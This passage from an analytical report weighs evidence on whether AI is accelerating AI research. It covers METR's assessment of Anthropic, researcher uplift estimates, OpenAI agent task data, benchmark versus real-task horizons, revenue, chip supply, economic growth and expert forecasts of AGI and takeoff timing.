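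By METR's figures, the current pace is 1.9 times the old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would therefore raise the pace to an estimated 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or roughly 1.7 times the old pace.

A stricter calculation divides the current pace by the pace Anthropic would achieve today without AI. The remaining 20% of the increase would still have raised the pace to 1.18, so the result is 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The difference from the simpler formula's result is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The table below illustrates that uncertainty using the simpler formula.

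| Growth compared with the old pace | AI caused half the increase | AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

A 1.7-fold acceleration is a much larger claim than a 1.7-fold uplift, because researchers' labour is only one of the things that improve AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would require. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

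Capabilities depend on both training compute and software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Improving software requires both experiments and labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra widens the software range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

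Under the same model, with the range before it was widened, an overall acceleration of 1.72 requires an uplift of about 4 to 6. An uplift of 1.7 would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 15–20% faster. So if METR's conclusion is right, either Anthropic's researchers have become several times as productive or something else is helping them.

### Evidence of uplift at Anthropic

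Some of Anthropic's figures suggest an uplift that large, but most measure only part of the job. Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. In the earlier example of a ten-week project, an AI that instantly wrote 80% of the code would make the whole project only 1.47 times as fast, the same as speeding up all the coding fivefold.

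In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His inference assumes that a line of AI-assisted code is worth as much as a line from before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

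Test results have risen even faster. Tom's Hardware reports a 76% success rate in May on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. However, a computer can easily score running speed, so this test covers the kind of work AI does best.

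Anthropic also has internal data on how far AI has automated its research. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated from these data and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This extrapolation is mainly evidence about when SAR might arrive, and the trend may slow if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

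The highest uplift figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, which staff answered with emoji reactions. In October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

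Answers also depend on what respondents think they are being asked. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for a demanding version of uplift. A fourfold acceleration means AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Finishing one report in a fifth of the usual time would not count as a fivefold acceleration in this sense.

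Tadepalli tests the high figures by considering the trades they imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing frontier AI. The percentages are so high because extra people partly duplicate one another's work, so in the underlying model, speeding everyone up sevenfold is worth about as much as having 50 times the staff. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

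OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%, though he expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

The comparison was with GPT-5.2, an earlier AI model, so the answers leave out whatever that model already contributed. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in late 2025, close to the start of METR's faster period, so it is a fair baseline for the change since then. The larger weakness is that the answers come from a company other than Anthropic. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by asking its own researchers the same questions.

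### More computing power for experiments

If uplift is smaller than Anthropic's polls suggest, something else must explain the faster progress. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, but later argued that compute for experiments is probably about as important as AI's help. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

Tadepalli thinks this growth is very likely. More productive researchers can each make use of more experiments, so a sensible company would give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, AI would progress 1.24 times as fast if experimental computing power were twice its trend level and everything else were unchanged.

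One such doubling explains only a factor of 1.24 in the 1.9-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 1.5 unexplained. To explain half of the acceleration (a factor of about 1.38, since 1.38 × 1.38 is about 1.9), experimental computing power would have to be about 2.8 times its trend level, if the same relationship holds at that scale. That is possible at a company growing as quickly as Anthropic, but METR's public findings don't include the figure needed to confirm it.

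METR's staff saw much more information than they could publish, including training compute in each area of research, and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is some reason to doubt that experiments explain half of it. The effects of AI and experiments are also hard to separate. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the extra experiments.

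However, the distinction matters for forecasting what happens after SAR. A company that uses 20% of its chips for experiments can double that share only twice, to 80%, before it has to wait for new chips. In a takeoff of less than a year, acceleration from shifting chips to experiments would run out quickly, whereas acceleration from better AI researchers could continue. If Tadepalli is right, METR's result is weaker evidence for a software-driven explosion than the 1.7-fold figure suggests.

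Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks. If help from AI now determined which companies led, those with the best internal models should be increasing their lead. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. Its catching up is also weak evidence about the overall pace of progress, because a follower can copy ideas that the leaders have already tried.

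### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about the work its AI systems do. Its first account, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October this had reached $2,400, according to the November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

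Those figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use AI, and an agent may produce much more or much less in a day of running time than a person does in a day of work. Task completion is more informative. OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

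Over the six months before the September account, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. SAR requires skill at deciding which tasks are worth doing, and OpenAI's records contain little evidence about that skill.

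OpenAI warns against treating activity as progress. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so Tadepalli's alternative explanation applies here too. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. Its success rates for January to July came from an AI classifier and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed at most of those tasks, the published rates were too high.

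### Real tasks and benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that company records discredit the benchmark trends. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores with horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the AI Futures Project's original "AI 2027" scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

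Naam estimated that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's real-task horizon, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and 177 times Google's, which implies about nine minutes there.

Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can usually score the result, which favours tidy problems. The two kinds of horizon also differ in how they measure human time. METR times people who are new to each task, while OpenAI's September account relied on an estimate of how long a person would take. If that estimate assumes someone who already knows the project, the same task counts as shorter than it would under METR's method.

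Using an 80% success rate also widens the gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of two-to-four-hour ones. A METR-style curve through those two points crosses 50% at about two hours. METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model is 27 hours, about 13 times as long, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 33-fold or 133-fold.

Success at OpenAI also falls more slowly with task length than it does in METR's tests, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length. Naam acknowledges critics' objection that some requests may be impossible. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of requests, for example because they are contradictory or depend on a missing file. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On METR's usual curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon by another factor of five,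 with no change in the AI's capability. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's human researchers would complete the same requests, so the share of impossible ones is unknown.

Naam also argues, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, that real-task horizons are growing much more slowly than extrapolated. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster growth. The success rate on these tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If success depends on task length as it does in METR's data, that rise equals about 1.75 doublings of the time horizon, or one every four months, compared with one every 3.6 months on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating harder tasks over time, so a comparison on a fixed set of tasks might show even faster growth.

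If both kinds of horizon keep growing at the benchmark rate, a constant 13-fold gap means a delay of about 13 months, and Naam's 33-fold gap would mean 18 months. Either delay would push back a forecast of SAR that relies on benchmark horizons, and could determine whether the working proposition's deadline is met. But a fixed delay would not affect how quickly superintelligence follows SAR. Only a widening gap would suggest that progress on real research is slower than the benchmarks imply, and the published data are too few and too inconsistent to show that the gap is widening.

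### Keeping up the present pace

Even if AI did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, progress might not accelerate further. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring and chip purchases used to grow quickly enough to make up for the loss of easy ideas at the old pace. If they keep growing at the same rate, AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the faster pace.

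Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. If software improved at twice that pace, its efficiency would grow ninefold a year, and under the growth equation research inputs would also have to grow ninefold a year to sustain it. Hiring and new chips supply a threefold increase, so AI would have to supply another threefold increase every year. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's simple model, the uplift to labour would have to grow ninefold a year.

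On this view, a company could automate more of its research each month and still advance at a constant speed. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview in the spring, and staff reported a twelvefold gain in October. METR describes the period since October 2025 with a single faster growth rate. We would expect both results if most of the extra uplift were going into harder problems. But this is weak evidence, because the staff reports are unreliable and a straight line fitted to a year of scores could miss a gradual change in the growth rate.

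Cotra expects by default that uplift will grow fast enough for acceleration to compound, and that a naive extrapolation would then reach superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding does not show that uplift will outpace the growing difficulty of further progress, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

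The objection is weaker after SAR, when people no longer limit how much research labour AI can add and progress could speed up, at least for a while. A steady doubled pace of progress in 2026 should therefore reduce confidence that today's feedback loop is already explosive, but it doesn't rule out a later burst.

### The redacted evidence

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not what it was. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this evidence to check AI's 80% share, test Tadepalli's explanation, or judge whether the acceleration can continue.

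Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But by the same reasoning, the more important a finding is to the takeoff debate, the stronger the case for keeping it secret. Full disclosure wouldn't have settled the debate either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

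Brinsa recounts an episode from August in which Anthropic's public report left out the uncertainty expressed in the confidential version. The public report put AI's speed-up of the company's research at less than twofold. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

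Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the criterion for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks the company had already met it.

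An AI company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Rapid progress attracts investors, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial share sale ever. But rapid progress also attracts regulators and triggers the company's own safety commitments.

METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. During the assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

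METR's judgment deserves substantial weight partly because it doesn't seem to have confirmed what the evaluators already believed. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But it is one judgment about one company. Cotra's calculation and the forecasts that others shortened in response are all based on it, so a forecaster who counts each as separate evidence will revise their own forecast too much.

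Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose more without publishing trade secrets by reporting sensitive measures to governments in confidence, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. These measures could include capital's share of research spending and how companies divide their computing power. Industry totals would show whether experimental computing power had grown faster than before, but they could hide one company pulling ahead of the rest. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

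## Revenue, economic growth and computing power

Companies can redact their research records, but outsiders can still track their sales, spending and chip purchases. If a company went from SAR to superintelligence in nine months, those figures might barely change, because a software-driven takeoff would run on chips the company already had. Its sales could even fall if it moved chips from serving customers to research. National statistics would come later than company figures. The US government first estimates a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends, and economists would then need more quarters to tell a lasting change from noise. Economic data can help to date SAR, but they are unlikely to reveal a takeoff in time for anyone to react.

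### Forecasting coding automation from revenue

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began using AI companies' revenue to forecast AC, their coding milestone. Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks because customers pay for work they find useful, whether or not a computer can score it, and a developer can't raise revenue by training on leaked answers.

The forecasters fit an exponential curve relating ECI scores to the leading developer's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They then guess how much revenue a developer would have on reaching AC, and use their model to estimate when AI will be capable enough to earn it. Because the curve relates revenue to capability instead of to the date, the forecast can allow for slower data centre construction or for AI speeding up its own development.

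At 15 ECI points a year, the curve implies tenfold annual revenue growth, which Anthropic has managed for several years. That can't last long, because a company earning $50 billion a year and growing at that rate would overtake the output of the United States, about $34 trillion, within three years. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown soon and put current growth at five- to sevenfold a year.

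The forecast date for AC depends more on the guess about revenue at AC than on the growth rate. If revenue grows sixfold a year, it takes about 15 months to rise tenfold. A forecaster who thought AC would come at ten times the revenue of August 2026 would expect it around the end of 2027, or in March 2029 if the multiple were a hundred. Forecasters can't tell from past sales which multiple is right.

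Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to ability, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can use more of its chips to serve customers, or raise its margins. The curve is unreliable over short periods. Lifland and colleagues put the best ECI score at 161 in August, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. On the curve, those 13 points correspond to about seven times the revenue, but no company should expect its customers to spend seven times as much after three months.

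Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that revenue, time horizons and coding uplift all gave similar dates for AC. But each forecaster chose the inputs to all three methods by judgment, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The three forecasters' median dates were still more than two years apart. The revenue method also ends at AC, so even a perfect revenue forecast would leave the speed of progress after SAR unknown.

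### Output and productivity

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. The four-year doubling in Christiano's output test requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate, and the one-year doubling requires 100%.

A four-year doubling that finishes by the end of 2031 would have to start by January 2028. If growth stayed at 3% throughout 2028, it would have to average 25% over the next three years. If growth were also 3% in 2029, it would have to average 37% over the last two years.

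AI has so far raised economic growth far less than a jump from 3% to 19% a year would. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to simulate recent years without the boom in data centres. It estimated that the boom had raised US output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. These gains accumulated from mid-2024, so even the larger one adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. A jump from 3% to 19% would add 16 percentage points, about 60 times as much.

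The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their computers rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of that rise. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but it wasn't an estimate of how much growth would have been lost without the boom. Furman thought at the time that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have offset about half of that loss.

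The newer estimate also has limits. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations rely on data from calm periods. More importantly for a takeoff forecast, the simulation covers the effects of spending on AI and of higher share prices but leaves out any work that AI does. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

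Other economists have also found little evidence that AI has raised productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that AI use is spreading quickly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think most of the improvement began before generative AI could have caused it. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while the efficiency with which the economy turns labour and capital into output grew by 0.07%, after adjusting for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment.

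### Why the effects are small

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a better model does not by itself shorten clinical trials, which would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want institutions to look for faster ways to test drugs, so they don't regard this delay as fixed.

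People who expect a software-driven takeoff can accept nearly all of this. They expect the decisive change to happen in a few AI companies, which can use a new training method without clinical trials or customers. Adoption there is already much faster than in the wider economy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. On this view, economic output could keep growing at 3% until after superintelligence exists.

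Both views predict small economic effects over the next two years, so small effects are little evidence for either. This is a problem for believers in a short takeoff, because growth figures can't support a theory that is compatible with any of them. They need to name other evidence that could prove them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues looked for such evidence by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

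Tadepalli argues that AI needs data from outside AI research. If so, the adoption argument is stronger for the step from SAR to superintelligence, because slow adoption in hospitals, courts and factories would lengthen the takeoff as well as delay its economic effects. If AI can instead learn what it needs from existing records and simulations, slow adoption would delay only the economic effects.

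### Chips and the capacity to run agents

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest chips, called Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

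The total stock of chips has grown a little faster than quarterly sales. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has recently slowed to 2.6-fold a year, close to the growth rate of sales. The two rates should converge because each year's purchases now make up most of the stock.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips run agents more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. The 4.6-fold figure is more relevant to the supply of AI labour in a takeoff. If that growth continued, a company that bought its share of new chips could run 4.6 times as many AI researchers each year without any improvement in software. Raw computing power is a better guide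 to the capacity for training runs and experiments, so the number of AI researchers may be growing faster than the computing power they need to test their ideas.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that two years' production of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. Their estimate depends on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that now limits chip production. These shipments are therefore one of the earliest public signs of how much automated labour companies could have a year or two later. They don't measure the quality of that labour, and data centre construction could delay the chips' use.

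Worldwide totals can also be misleading, because the leading developers are growing faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI expects both companies' computing capacity to grow roughly fourfold in 2026. The slowdown in worldwide chip sales since 2023 has not yet affected the companies most likely to achieve SAR.

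### Investment and share prices

A shortage of money could slow the AI buildout. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so investors' confidence would affect how many chips they could buy.

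That confidence has been high. Furman calculates that seven companies produced about 40% of the US stock market's gains since the launch of ChatGPT. Their combined value has more than tripled in that time, while all other listed companies have gained about 50%. Analysts have also kept raising their forecasts of spending on data centres, though in November Furman left open whether they would continue to do so.

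AI shares could fall even while AI kept improving. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and a company could come close to SAR while competition or regulation kept its profits low. A long slump would matter to a takeoff forecast mainly because it could reduce chip purchases. Its effect on the wider economy might be modest. In Furman's simulation, losing both the data centre boom and the gains in AI shares would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second.

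### What a slowdown in computing would test

A slowdown in chip purchases would help show whether AI progress depends mainly on hardware, which is hard to tell while hardware and AI-driven research are both growing. Progress should slow along with the hardware if it depends mainly on chips, but continue at close to its old pace if AI-driven research can replace the missing ones.

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its software becomes three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. Suppose also that this raises its ECI scores by 14 points a year, and that equal percentage gains in effective compute always add equal numbers of points. If growth in computing power then fell from fourfold to twofold, the results might look like this:

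| Effect on software | Software improvement per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 10 |
| Fewer experiments slow it down | 1.7-fold | 7 |
| AI research makes up for the missing chips | 6-fold | 14 |

The last row would be strong evidence for a powerful feedback loop, since software progress would have sped up with less help from hardware. The middle row would suggest that experiments limit research, which would count against a short takeoff even after SAR, because millions of AI researchers would face the same limit.

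The test's results would be hard to interpret. A developer could protect its research by taking chips from customers, so its total computing power would be a poor measure of what research received unless it also published the split. Models released during the first months of a slowdown would come from training runs planned before it. A market slump might also lead to layoffs, which would slow research for reasons other than computing power. A single strong release can beat the trend by several points, so distinguishing 10 points a year from 14 would probably take well over a year of results.

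The slowdown would also have to be large to show up in ECI scores. OpenAI expects its data centres' power capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025. Other influences on ECI scores could easily hide a change that small.

### Which series lead

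Over the next two years, chip and memory shipments will change first, revenue will roughly keep pace with released models, and economic output and productivity will change later. Share prices also move early, but for so many reasons that they provide little evidence about a takeoff.

| Series | Timing | Best use before the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory shipments | Lead computing capacity by months or more | Estimating how many AI researchers and experiments companies could run |
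| Computing power at each leading developer | Leads new models | Testing whether progress survives a slowdown in hardware |
| AI company revenue | Follows released models and misses internal ones | Helping to date AC |
| Output and productivity | Lag, possibly by years | Measuring AI's effect on the economy |
| AI share prices | Move early, but for many reasons | Warning of a shortage of money for chips |

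Ordinary output growth through 2028 should barely change the probability of the working proposition. But if world growth suddenly rose to 6% without a recovery from recession or another obvious cause, AI would probably already be doing a large share of the world's work, which would make SAR by the end of 2031 much more likely. This growth would be weaker evidence about the speed of progress after SAR, because slower, broader automation could also produce it.

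## Surveys, expert forecasts and how they have been revised

People who follow the same benchmark scores, trials and company reports give dates for advanced AI that range from 2027 into the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things. Hardly anyone has published a probability for the working proposition. Most forecasts give a date for some level of ability but do not estimate how long the next step would take.

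### Who expects what

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panel answered in April and May 2026, half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

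The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally gives a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

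Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its predicted date. Mowshowitz relays new forecasts by Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the survey with other methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would fully automate labour.

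| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
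| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

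The last two dates are 69 years apart, though they come from the same survey of one profession. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But they find that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so these answers can't support a precise date.

Different definitions also explain much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's. If an AI in 2027 could think as well as a typical person, it would meet Legg's standard but not the panel's, which requires a system that outperforms nine out of ten tax lawyers and air traffic controllers at an acceptable price. The panel's standard also excludes a system that a company keeps for its own research. And because the question is about when most panelists will agree that the standard has been met, the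 forecast date could fall well after such a system exists. Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misread, and according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because of an error in how it presented a question of this kind.

The gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project is harder to explain by differences in definition. TED-AI must match top experts, which is a higher standard than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so it should arrive later. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median panel expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's conditions on price and public sale, along with the news since May, explain some of the difference,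 but probably not most of it.

That fits what others have found about experts in general. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in the panel's first forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

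### Asking researchers about the loop

Researchers have asked about acceleration directly in a few studies. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, given various hypothetical test results. These predictions are more relevant to takeoff than any forecast of an AGI date, but the samples are too small to represent either group.

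Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects without people. Their predictions diverged after that point, where a takeoff as defined here would begin. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

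Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies. Interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Twenty of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and ten more through contacts and recommendations. They included critics of the idea, but people who had never thought about it were unlikely to be in the sample, so the result isn't an estimate of what the whole field believes.

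Participants heard an intelligence explosion described as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. The description gave no time frame, so someone who expects the explosion to take ten years and someone who expects six months could both accept it. Nearly all participants were willing to discuss such an explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, but that is almost no evidence about whether it would take less than a year.

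### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

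Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI's score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Williams also recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold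 medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

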